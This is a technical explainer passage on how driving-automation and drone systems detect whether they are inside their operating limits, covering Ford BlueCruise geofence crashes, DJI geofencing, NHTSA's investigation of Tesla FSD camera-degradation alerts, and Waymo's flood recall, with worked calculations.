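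### Two crashes inside Ford's geofence

Ford's BlueCruise applies a geofence to one of its two modes. The hands-free mode works only in "Blue Zones", which are limited-access highways that have detailed maps and meet criteria for lane width and curvature. In the other mode, the car can steer on any type of road, but the driver must keep their hands on the wheel.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles on interstate highways at night, killing three people in total. Both cars were in hands-free mode on approved roads, so the geofence worked as Ford intended. The NTSB attributed the crashes mainly to the Ford drivers, one distracted and the other impaired by alcohol and probably also distracted.

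Although a map can exclude crossing traffic by leaving out junctions, an approved road can still present situations that the system can't handle, such as a broken-down car. Ford allowed hands-free driving up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph it had designed the cruise control not to slow for vehicles that the sensors had never detected moving, because signs and bridges could cause false alarms. Two of its cars hit stationary vehicles at about 75 and 72 mph. Automatic emergency braking remained as a backup, but the NTSB judged that it probably couldn't handle these situations.

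The second crash, in Philadelphia, was also in roadworks, where the speed limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph. Roadworks and lower speed limits do not by themselves switch off hands-free BlueCruise, but closed or narrowed lanes usually do, because the system needs visible markings and a minimum lane width. An optional function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, can adjust the car's speed to the posted limit, but the driver could set it to exceed that limit by up to 20 mph. Investigators could not determine whether the function was on or what speed limit it had detected, because none of the car's recorders stored this information.

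The NTSB called it a deficiency that Ford permitted hands-free driving in roadworks with reduced speed limits. It made recommendations to Ford on speed, emergency braking and driver monitoring, but did not ask the company to block hands-free driving in those zones. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would set maximum speeds based on what a whole system can do. Shepardson reported that Ford promised to seriously consider the recommendations and that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

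### How a car works out which road it is on

A road geofence takes four steps to get from a satellite signal to a permission, and each can go wrong.

The car first estimates its position. Satellite positioning is typically accurate to a few metres under open sky. Near tall buildings, reflected signals can increase the error to tens of metres. In a tunnel there is no signal, so the car adds up its movements from wheel speeds and motion sensors. A 1% error in measured distance makes the position estimate 20 m off after 2 km. Correction services and landmarks, like those Drive Pilot uses, reduce the error.

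Next, the car matches the position to a road. This is difficult when two roads run side by side, as with the service roads beside many Texas interstates, which have junctions and driveways. Suppose the motorway and the service road are 20 m apart, and the estimated position lies between them, 8 m from the motorway and 12 m from the service road. If the position errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 5 m, the likelihood ratio is

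exp[(12² − 8²) / (2 × 5²)] = exp(1.6) ≈ 5

The evidence favours the motorway by only five to one, which is too weak for a safety decision. More readings would help if their errors were independent, but a reflection from one building shifts several readings in the same direction. Heading can't distinguish between parallel roads. The car's recent path is much better evidence. If the car was certainly on the motorway a kilometre ago and has passed no exit since, it can't be on the service road.

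This reasoning is weakest at an exit. A ramp that leaves the motorway at 4 degrees is 10 m away from it after 143 m. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that needs 10 m of separation to distinguish the two roads will take almost five seconds to detect that it has left the motorway. Cameras can shorten the delay by showing that the car has crossed into the exit lane. A street under an elevated motorway causes a similar problem because the two have the same horizontal coordinates, and satellite receivers measure height less accurately than horizontal position.

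In the third step, the car looks up the attributes of the matched road, such as access control, dividers and speed limit. At Williston, the lookup returned accurate data, but for the wrong attribute. Even the right attribute may be missing for some roads, so the designer must decide whether the system should refuse to operate on them.

Finally, the car repeats the lookup for the road ahead, applying Shakeri's membership test to successive points along the route until one fails. If the driver has not entered a destination, the car has to assume a path, usually the continuation of the main road. A position error of 10 m along the direction of travel does little harm, since at 30 m/s it changes the warning time by a third of a second, but a sideways error of the same size can match the car to the wrong road.

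All of this assumes that the map is current. A list of permitted roads tends to fail safely when it is incomplete, because drivers simply can't use the system on a new motorway that isn't in the map. Outdated entries are more dangerous, such as a highway that has since gained a junction. Roadworks can also make entries wrong for a few nights at a time. Operators can send temporary closures to their vehicles, and Waymo used map changes in 2026 to keep its robotaxis away from floods, but operators can only do this once they know about the obstruction.

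### Sensing the road directly

A car can also use its sensors to work out what kind of road it is on. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys this field, which it treats separately from detecting other road users. It covers recognizing lanes, edges, signs and similar elements, and combining them into a description that a map or a driving system can use.

Road geometry is easier to check. A camera system can fit the curve y = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² to each lane line, where x is the distance ahead and y is the sideways offset. The difference between the two values of c₀ gives the lane width. For a gentle bend, the radius is about 1/(2c₂), so c₂ = 0.001 per metre means a radius of 500 m. The car can compare the lane width and radius with its limits before it reaches the bend. The Autopilot version in the Williston car estimated curvature from sideways acceleration, which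 is v²/R for speed v and radius R. That method works in fog but gives no result until the car is in the bend.

Road type is harder to check, because a limited-access road is defined by what it lacks. Blue or green direction signs, a median barrier and wide shoulders all suggest a motorway, but US-27A also had a median. A single driveway or traffic light disproves limited access immediately, but confirming it takes much longer. The road at Delray Beach had 34 access points in five miles, an average of one every 237 m. If they were randomly spaced, the chance of driving 1 km without passing one would be exp(−1000/237), or about 1.5%. A camera that recognised every driveway could rule out that kind of road fairly confidently if it saw none for a kilometre, or 32 seconds at 69 mph. In practice it would need longer, because hedges and parked lorries would hide some driveways.

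The map immediately shows whether the system's location is within its operational design domain, while the camera can detect changes since the map was surveyed. A system that uses both needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

Ford's system uses the camera's speed limit when it differs from the map's. This makes sense for a temporary sign, but a camera can also read a sign that applies to the exit ramp beside the car. A more cautious system would use the lower of the two limits until it resolved the conflict.

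The cautious rule is to let the system operate only when the map and the camera both indicate that the road is suitable. Suppose the map misclassifies 1 in 1,000 unsuitable road sections as suitable, and the camera 1 in 50. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 in 50,000 unsuitable sections. But if they also misclassify suitable sections at these rates, the system will refuse to operate on about 2% of them, mostly because of the camera. Designers can reduce these refusals by relying on the map for permanent attributes such as access control, unless the camera detects something that contradicts it, such as a traffic light on a supposed motorway. The system should then prepare to hand over control. It can also report the contradiction to help correct the map, as the survey describes a move from fixed maps towards ones that vehicles help to update.

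### Fences for drones

GM's map lists where Super Cruise may operate, whereas most drone geofences use a database of places where the drone may not fly, such as around airports and prisons. Super Cruise will therefore not operate on a road missing from GM's map, but if a new heliport is missing from the drone's database, the geofence will not stop the drone from flying over it.

Checking a geofence is simpler for a drone than for a road vehicle. The monitor compares the drone's estimated position with a boundary on the map, which often has a floor and a ceiling. It doesn't have to match the position to a road or infer anything from a camera image. But a drone that begins to brake at the boundary will cross it, so the system has to react some distance before.

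That distance has three parts. The drone may be closer to the boundary than it estimates, by up to the position error e. It then flies on at speed v during the reaction delay t, covering vt. Finally it brakes at a rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2 and covers v²/(2a). The margin is the sum:

M = e + vt + v²/(2a)

With a 5 m position error, a delay of 0.5 s, a speed of 15 m/s and braking at 3 m/s²:

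M = 5 + 7.5 + 37.5 = 50 m

Most of the margin is braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

| Speed | Position error | Reaction | Braking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 2.5 m | 4.2 m | 11.7 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 5 m | 16.7 m | 26.7 m |
| 15 m/s | 5 m | 7.5 m | 37.5 m | 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 66.7 m | 81.7 m |

Halving the delay at 15 m/s would save less than 4 m, while slowing to 10 m/s saves 23 m. A designer can therefore let the drone fly closer to the fence if it flies more slowly. Solving the equation for speed gives the highest safe value at a distance d from the boundary:

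v = a[√(t² + 2(d − e)/a) − t]

At 20 m from the boundary, this comes to 8.1 m/s. If the software lowers the permitted speed in steps according to this formula, the fence becomes a graded boundary that limits the drone's speed before prohibiting any movement.

The margin depends on the assumed braking and position error. A tailwind can weaken the braking, and if the same drone slows at 2 m/s² instead of 3, it needs a margin of 69 m. If the receiver's error stays within 5 m only 95% of the time, it will be larger the other 5%. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air and has to turn away. At 15 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, its turning radius is about 40 m, close to the braking distance in the example.

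The formula also doesn't cover a position that is completely wrong. A drone usually navigates and checks its fence with the same satellite receiver, so false signals can cause a common-cause failure in which the drone crosses the boundary while the monitor still reports a safe distance. A barometer gives some protection against height errors, and a downward-facing camera can independently measure movement over the ground. If no position is available, the monitor has to report "unknown", and the system needs a rule for how to respond, such as by landing.

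### DJI's change from barriers to warnings

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, enforced its geofences for about a decade. Its software prevented take-off inside restricted zones and stopped drones at the zones' edges, unless the company had unlocked the zone for the pilot. In January 2025 DJI stopped this enforcement in the United States. It replaced its own zones with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned the former no-fly zones into "enhanced warning zones". The app now warns the pilot, who can dismiss the warning and fly on. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

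The company gave reasons similar to Tesla's. It argued that aviation rules make the operator responsible for the flight and that the FAA does not require manufacturers to enforce geofences. Authorities now publish official maps of restricted areas, and most drones must broadcast their identity and position, which helps the police find offenders. Enforced zones had also delayed people with permission to fly, including emergency services that had to request an unlock. These delays were in effect false alarms, because the geofence had no information about the permission.

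Brendan Schulman, who had led DJI's policy work, objected that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was most concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Identification helps catch such a pilot afterwards but does not keep the drone away from an aircraft. Just days earlier, a drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and damaged its wing, which added to the criticism.

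That collision partly supports both sides. It happened inside a temporary flight restriction, the aerial equivalent of roadworks, and the pilot's lawyers later said he had relied on the drone's geofence and it had failed. An enforced geofence can make people less careful about zones it does not include. But the remedy is more current data, which a geofence that only warns the pilot needs as much as one that blocks the flight.

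A geofence also needs a larger margin if it only warns the pilot. The 0.5 s delay in the worked example is plausible for software that brakes the drone by itself. If a pilot takes 3 s to notice the alert, understand it and pull back the stick, the drone travels 45 m before it starts braking, instead of 7.5 m, and the margin grows from 50 m to 87.5 m.

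## Tesla's camera degradation detection and the crashes under investigation

A system needs sensor self-diagnosis to detect that mud covers a camera lens or that low sun has washed out the picture, because a geofence can't detect either problem. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) depends heavily on self-diagnosis because it detects what is on the road ahead only with cameras. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. NHTSA has been investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility since October 2024, and is now focused mainly on whether the car detects degraded camera performance and warns the driver in time.

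### How a system can check a camera

The simplest checks measure properties of the image. Glare saturates pixels, meaning they reach the highest value the sensor can record. Fog reduces contrast, and a dirty or wet lens blurs edges. All of these signs also have harmless causes. A snowfield has little contrast on a clear day, and a white lorry in sunshine can saturate many pixels.

Averages over the whole image can also miss dangerous glare. In a camera with 1,280 by 960 pixels and a 50-degree field of view, a car 100 m ahead fills about 25 by 21 pixels, or 0.04% of the image. A patch of glare 100 pixels square could hide that car completely while saturating only 0.8% of the image. If the alarm threshold is set that low for the whole image, reflections from wet tarmac will keep triggering it, so it makes more sense to apply a strict limit only to the part of the image that contains the road.

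Fog requires a check that takes distance into account. The contrast of a dark object against the horizon falls roughly as

C(d) = C₀ e^(−3d/V)

where d is the distance, C₀ is the contrast close up, and V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If V is 150 m, an object keeps 67% of its contrast at 20 m, 22% at 75 m and 5% at 150 m. The road just beyond the bonnet looks almost normal while a car at 150 m has nearly vanished.

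Movement also helps reveal dirt on a lens, because the dirt stays on the same pixels while the rest of the scene moves. This works less well for a thin, even film of condensation, and not at all before the car starts moving.

Tesla's software has failed to detect even simple blockages. Its Smart Summon function drives a car slowly through a car park while the user supervises from a phone. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes in which snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras. The software did not detect the snow, and the cars hit parked vehicles. The app showed both users the obstructed picture, but neither stopped the car. In January 2025 Tesla released updates that helped the software miss fewer blockages caused by snow or condensation. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because such incidents were rare and minor.

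A learned classifier can combine many signs of degradation. Engineers train it on images that people have labelled as clear or degraded. It then scores each new image, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a cutoff. It can detect patterns that no simple formula describes, but it will probably perform poorly in conditions that are rare in its training data, such as dust storms.

All these methods rely on the camera's own picture, which limits what they can detect. An image of an empty road in light haze may be almost identical to one of the same road with a pale car hidden in the haze, and a classifier that has only the image can't reliably tell them apart. Radar can detect the car, so a cross-check between radar and cameras, like the one in Drive Pilot, can reveal a problem even when the picture looks fine.

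The cross-check gives no information on an empty road, and when the two sensors disagree, it doesn't show which is wrong. Many radar systems also ignore stationary objects, so there may be no radar reading to compare when a broken-down car blocks the lane.

A car whose only sensors are cameras can detect degraded visibility by comparing one camera's images with another's, but sun glare can affect all the forward-facing cameras at once. The software can also compare current images with earlier ones. If it has tracked a vehicle ahead for ten seconds and the vehicle disappears without changing lanes, the image is probably degraded. This second check doesn't help if the software never detected the vehicle.

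### From radar to cameras alone

Tesla's cars used both radar and cameras until mid-2021, when the company began removing the radar and called the new arrangement Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system was meant to detect when the cameras' performance had deteriorated and alert the driver.

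On 28 November 2023, a Model Y running FSD killed Johna Story, a 71-year-old pedestrian, on a highway in Arizona. Fortune (2024) reported that the crash happened in Rimrock and that the car was a 2021 model. According to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*, Story had left her own vehicle to help direct traffic around an earlier accident, where sun glare was impairing drivers' vision. Her family sued Tesla and settled on undisclosed terms, without establishing whether a better monitor would have saved her.

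The Tesla's driver was supposed to be supervising, but the glare affected people too. A driver is a weaker backup in glare than when visibility is good, because the same sun can impair both the driver's vision and the car's cameras, and a driver who has trouble seeing may rely more on the car.

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day, it began developing an update to the degradation detection system. The dates suggest a connection, and NHTSA also refers to updates Tesla made in response to known crashes.

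NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24031, that October after finding four crashes in which a Tesla on FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected problem as a failure of the system's engineering controls "to react appropriately" to such conditions. By March 2026 the agency had changed this to a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The original description covers everything the car does in poor visibility, including steering and braking, while the revised one covers only the monitor, which could be defective even if FSD drove through most fog without trouble.

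### Nine crashes and an estimate of three

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency now counted nine crashes, including one that was fatal and one that caused an injury, and planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

The agency reported that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Both count as missed exits from the operational design domain, because an alert that late is of little use to the driver. The agency found more crashes in Tesla's responses that happened in similar surroundings, with a missing or late alert. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

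These are NHTSA's findings from the crash data. The agency still only alleges that the monitor has a safety defect, and uses the term "alleged defect" in its letters. An engineering analysis can end in a recall, but the agency can also close it without one.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update begun in June 2024 "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This could mean that the driver would have received an earlier alert, which might not have prevented the crash. The analysis implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency is concerned about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

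Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are not enough to tell whether FSD is more or less dangerous in fog than a human driver, because that would require the distance the cars drove in fog and a comparable figure for human drivers. NHTSA believes such crashes may also be under-reported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing them uniformly. The agency has since asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so any crash rate for fog or glare would still rely on estimated mileage.

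If a system is supposed to warn of impaired cameras and the warning comes just before impact, the warning has failed, however rarely this happens. The rate of these failures would show how much harm they cause and whether fixing them is worth the additional false alarms.

### Timing an alert

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests that together make a good list of what an outsider would have to know to judge any ODD monitor. NHTSA first defines the conditions it is asking about as those the car can't clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights, and it can sometimes handle bright light by adjusting the exposure.

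The agency wants to know how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged. It also asks how long the alert takes to appear and how much time then passes before FSD disengages. With these intervals, it could calculate how far a car travels before anyone responds. In this example, which uses invented times, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) rounds a bend into low sun.

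| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Glare begins, system recognises it | 1.5 s | 45 m |
| System alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Driver reacts and brakes | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| Car stops, braking at 6 m/s² | 5 s | 75 m |
| Total | 9.5 s | 210 m |

A stationary car 150 m beyond the bend would be well inside that distance. The monitor in this example isn't especially slow, but glare can arrive without warning, unlike a distant fog bank.

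NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement. If the car in the example began to slow at a gentle 2 m/s² as soon as it recognised the glare, it would stop in 174 m instead of 210 m. But if FSD disengaged one second after the alert and the driver needed 2.5 seconds to react, nobody would control the car for 1.5 seconds, or about 45 m.

NHTSA's count includes any crash in reduced visibility where FSD was active at some point in the preceding 15 seconds, even if the system handed over control at the last second. Without such a rule, a system that switched itself off just before impact would appear to have had no crashes.

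The letter also covers the distances at which the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These distances could define "degraded" independently of the monitor's own score, since a camera is inadequate for a given speed if the car can't stop within the camera's detection distance. Suppose this distance is 80 m in fog. A car that brakes at 6 m/s², starting half a second after detection, can stop in time from up to about 101 km/h. If the driver has to brake and takes 2.5 seconds to start, the limit drops to about 70 km/h. A system could therefore treat visibility as a graded boundary and slow the car as the fog thickens.

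Tesla must also describe the conditions in which FSD stays engaged, those in which it hands over and those it can't recognise. This is in effect a request for the visibility limits of FSD's operational design domain (ODD), which the company's public statements don't supply. NHTSA quotes, for example, Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Taken literally, Musk's statement means that no weather is outside FSD's ODD, so a degradation alert would have no limit to enforce.

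### Fewer alarms, more misses

Two further requests concern the classifier. NHTSA asks for the cutoff and the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for both Vision Failsafe, an older Tesla component, and Vision Failsafe Ranker. A true positive here is a degraded image that triggers the failsafe, and a false negative is a degraded image that doesn't.

It needs all four numbers because a single measure of accuracy can mislead. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a test set contains 10,000 video clips, 200 of which show degraded visibility, and the engineers compare two cutoffs.

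| Result | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded, alarm (true positive) | 180 | 140 |
| Degraded, no alarm (false negative) | 20 | 60 |
| Clear, alarm (false positive) | 490 | 49 |
| Clear, no alarm (true negative) | 9,310 | 9,751 |
| Clips classified correctly | 94.9% | 98.9% |

Raising the cutoff removes 90% of false alarms and increases overall accuracy by four percentage points, but it also triples the number of missed degradations. Accuracy rises because clear clips are much more common than degraded ones, so a company that reported only accuracy could present the change as a straightforward improvement.

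NHTSA also asks how many examples in each data set show fog, glare or airborne dust. If only 5 of the 200 degraded clips showed dust, a classifier could miss all 5 and still detect 97.5% of the degraded clips. The agency also wants ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition, which would let it check whether the labels make sense.

In the letter, NHTSA also requires Tesla to describe, for every FSD update since April 2023, any change meant to reduce false detections, and the unnecessary braking they cause, in connection with reduced visibility. Tesla must report how each change affected the rate of missed detections. NHTSA has not established that Tesla made the degradation monitor less sensitive to reduce false detections, but an earlier investigation shows why the agency would want to know.

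Drivers of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars had complained of "phantom braking", in which the car suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph with nothing in front of it. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), many incidents were on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the surface. There were about 25,900 reports in total and no identified collisions. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022. Complaints later fell to three in the first half of 2026, and NHTSA closed the case in June without requiring any action.

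Phantom braking involves falsely detecting an obstacle rather than falsely reporting that the cameras are impaired, but a manufacturer learns about both kinds of false alarm from annoyed customers. Missed degradation produces hardly any complaints. If FSD drives through fog on an empty road without detecting that its cameras are impaired, the driver has nothing to report. A company that tuned its software mainly on complaints would therefore tend to make it less sensitive, even if nobody intended to reduce safety.

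The alert matters as much as the detection. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The classifier's counts would not reflect this change, because a correct detection counts as a true positive even if the driver never notices the message. NHTSA wants Tesla's reasons for the change and any studies of how it affected drivers' ability to respond. A driver who is watching the road, as a Level 2 driver should be, can easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen. There is still a respectable argument for a quieter alert, since people learn to ignore a chime that sounds too often, and red is more useful if the car keeps it for emergencies. It is not publicly known whether Tesla tested the change before making it.

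An attentive driver can see fog or glare without an alert, which is the strongest reason for treating a Level 2 monitor more leniently than a Level 3 one. But the driver can't see how much the cameras have lost. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD. The agency also quotes Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed this would have little reason to take over in ordinary fog.

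### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla maintains that better use of the cameras solves much of the problem. In Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asked about sun glare, fog and dust. Musk answered that glare does not blind the camera because Tesla uses "direct photon count". Cameras normally pass the sensor's readings through an image processor to produce a picture for people to view. Musk said that this processing washes out the image when the camera points at the sun, and that skipping it lets a Tesla "drive pretty much straight at the sun". He also said that the system sees as well as people do in fog, and probably slightly better than the average person.

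The claim about glare is plausible up to a point. A sensor might record 4,096 levels of brightness, while the processed picture has only 256. Two areas that differ by a few levels in the raw data may look identical in the picture, so a grey car in front of a bright sky could disappear. Software that uses the raw data can still detect the difference. But once a pixel is saturated, the raw reading contains no more detail than the processed one. A dirty lens also scatters light before it reaches the sensor, so the raw data includes the resulting haze too.

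Fog is harder because it reduces contrast before the light reaches the camera. If using raw data let the software detect a black object at 2% contrast instead of 5%, its range would grow by about 30% by the formula above, from 150 m to 196 m in the earlier example. In thick fog with 50 m of visibility, the same improvement would add only 15 m. Random variation in the number of photons also limits detection. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has noise of about √10,000 = 100, or 1% of the signal, so the software can't detect contrasts much below 1% unless it combines many pixels.

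A more capable camera still needs a monitor, which must detect the new point at which the camera becomes inadequate. A cutoff that suited the processed images may be wrong for the raw data, so NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted its failsafes when it introduced photon counting. The agency also asks which cars have photon counting, and the answer may differ for older vehicles. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported Musk's admission that the computers and cameras installed from early 2019 to early 2023 are not good enough for driving without supervision, though the admission was not specifically about glare. Tesla has said that it changed the cameras on older vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

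In July 2025, Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on photon counting that included data from low-visibility situations. The company argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) that publication would help competitors. That may well be true, but confidentiality leaves the public with Musk's description of the technology without the measurements that would support it.

Musk's other arguments concern cost and noise. On the 2025 call he said a Tesla costs perhaps a fifth or a quarter as much as a Waymo robotaxi, which carries what he called "an expensive sensor suite". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk told the site's editor, Fred Lambert, that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone,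 but said that no such radar existed. Lambert replied that it did. Tesla's engineers had reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep the radar.

The argument about noise is partly right for older radar. If a unit can only separate objects that are 5 degrees apart, they must be almost 9 m apart at 100 m, which is more than two lanes. The radar may not be able to tell a car on the shoulder from one straight ahead, and braking for every such reflection would be dangerous. But a reading too imprecise to justify braking can still be good enough to check a camera. If the radar repeatedly tracks moving vehicles that the cameras don't detect, the system could warn the driver or slow down slightly without knowing exactly which lane the vehicles are in. Musk discusses radar as an aid to driving and mostly doesn't address its use for checking cameras.

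Complaints of phantom braking rose after Tesla began removing the radar, which counts against the view that radar was the source of the noise. Complaints then fell to almost nothing in cars that still had no radar, so software changes apparently fixed most of the problem. The record does not show what happened to missed detections over the same period.

During the first phase of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and has asked for the test records and internal messages behind it. Electrek, guessing from the title, expects the document to show that Tesla knew radar would detect things the cameras miss.

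Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the changes made to reduce false alarms. Answers on the intervals, the classifier counts and the reasons for the quieter alert were still due in August. As of early December, there is no sign of a recall or a decision to close the case, and none of these answers is public. NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

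## Waymo and flooded roads in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section it could not cross on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, operates its cars at Level 4, so they have no driver to notice what the system misses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May, the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into a creek, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported. This differs from the Tesla investigation, in which NHTSA suspects that the cars failed to detect a problem in time.

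Waymo restricted its service the same day, and four days later its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 of its vehicles that could drive without a person on board. Waymo owns them all, so it could apply changes to the whole fleet at once. It said the defect was that, on faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

### Detecting water without stopping for it

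Waymo left the space for the defect's cause blank. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributed the defect to decision software with no firm rule to stop for water. But Waymo's cars could respond to water in at least some situations. Motor1 reported an earlier case in which a car on a flooded street made a three-point turn, drove out by itself and took its passenger to the destination. Because the recall concerns only faster roads, the cars' response may have depended on speed.

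The judgement is harder at higher speeds because the software has to make it from farther away. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs 16 m to stop from 25 mph and 40 m from 40 mph. A sensor 2 m above the ground views water at an angle of about 7 degrees to the surface from 16 m away, and about 3 degrees from 40 m. At such shallow angles, a camera mostly records reflections and a smooth surface tends to deflect lidar pulses away from the car, and neither effect reveals how deep the water is.

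The depth of the water matters most. A 2,200 kg car with a footprint of 9 m² floats when it displaces 2.2 m³ of water. If none leaks in, this happens when the water is about 24 cm above the bottom of the car's body. The tyres lose grip before that, and a current can then push the car sideways. A system with a precise height map could estimate the depth from the position of the water's edge. If the map shows the road at 100.6 m at the water's edge and 100.0 m at the lowest point of the dip, the water is 60 cm deep at that lowest point, assuming its surface is level. The map's heights must be accurate to a few centimetres, and the estimate will be wrong if the flood has washed away part of the road.

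With evidence like this, the software will often conclude only that the water might be too deep, so it needs a rule for how likely is likely enough. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, F the cost of driving into a deep flood and S the cost of stopping needlessly. Stopping is the better choice when

pF > (1 − p)S, which is the same as p > S/(S + F)

If driving into floodwater is 200 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road because another vehicle may hit the stationary car from behind. If that makes the stop ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/21, or about 5%. These ratios are invented, but they show why a designer might reasonably set a higher threshold on fast roads. They also show that "potentially untraversable" would usually be enough to justify stopping.

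Slowing down first is sensible because it gives the sensors time to get a better view. At 5 m/s (18 km/h), the same brakes stop the car in about 3 m, so the software can wait to decide until the water is a few metres away. This graded boundary protects the car only if the last step is a stop, and the San Antonio car slowed down but did not stop.

### Closing roads instead of changing the car

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow what it calls the approved scope of operation, in effect the ODD, to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The remedy didn't change how a car responds to water. The map changes work like the geofence in Super Cruise, except that the permitted area can shrink when a storm is coming.

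The remedy relies on conditions that the operator can look up, such as whether heavy rain is likely near a fast road that tends to flood, instead of relying on the car to judge whether the water ahead is too deep. The lookup doesn't depend on the car's sensors, but it is much less precise. If Waymo closes 50 road sections to its cars for a storm and 2 of them flood, the other 48 closures were unnecessary, even if each was reasonable given the forecast. If a road that Waymo hasn't closed floods, a car that reaches it still has the original defect.

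On 11 May, NHTSA replied in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not supplied a remedy, and required an amended filing that described one. According to Transport Topics, Waymo said it was working on additional software safeguards. No amended filing with a final remedy had become public by early December, so the restrictions on where and when the cars drive remain the only remedy on record.

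### Atlanta, before the alert

On 20 May, more than 2 inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Midtown and got stuck. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Waymo had to recover only that car, but the company said the flooding had also "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others.

Waymo said the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any alert about possible flash flooding. Waymo uses these alerts to plan its operations. The recall filing describes only weather controls and map changes, although The Next Web called the incident the failure of a software patch. The Atlanta car therefore probably responded to water as the San Antonio car had, and the controls that should have kept it off the street had no alert to trigger them. Waymo did not say in its explanation whether the car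 itself detected the water.

Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and resumed it in Atlanta a week later. San Antonio had already been without service since late April.

Official alerts had worked better as a trigger on 25 December 2025, when Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of an early-morning flash flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). An operator can safely stop service when an alert is issued, but it can't assume the streets are passable without one, because forecasters write alerts for the public and for whole districts. A blocked drain can flood one underpass in ten minutes under rain that would never justify a warning for the city.

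### Cars as weather stations

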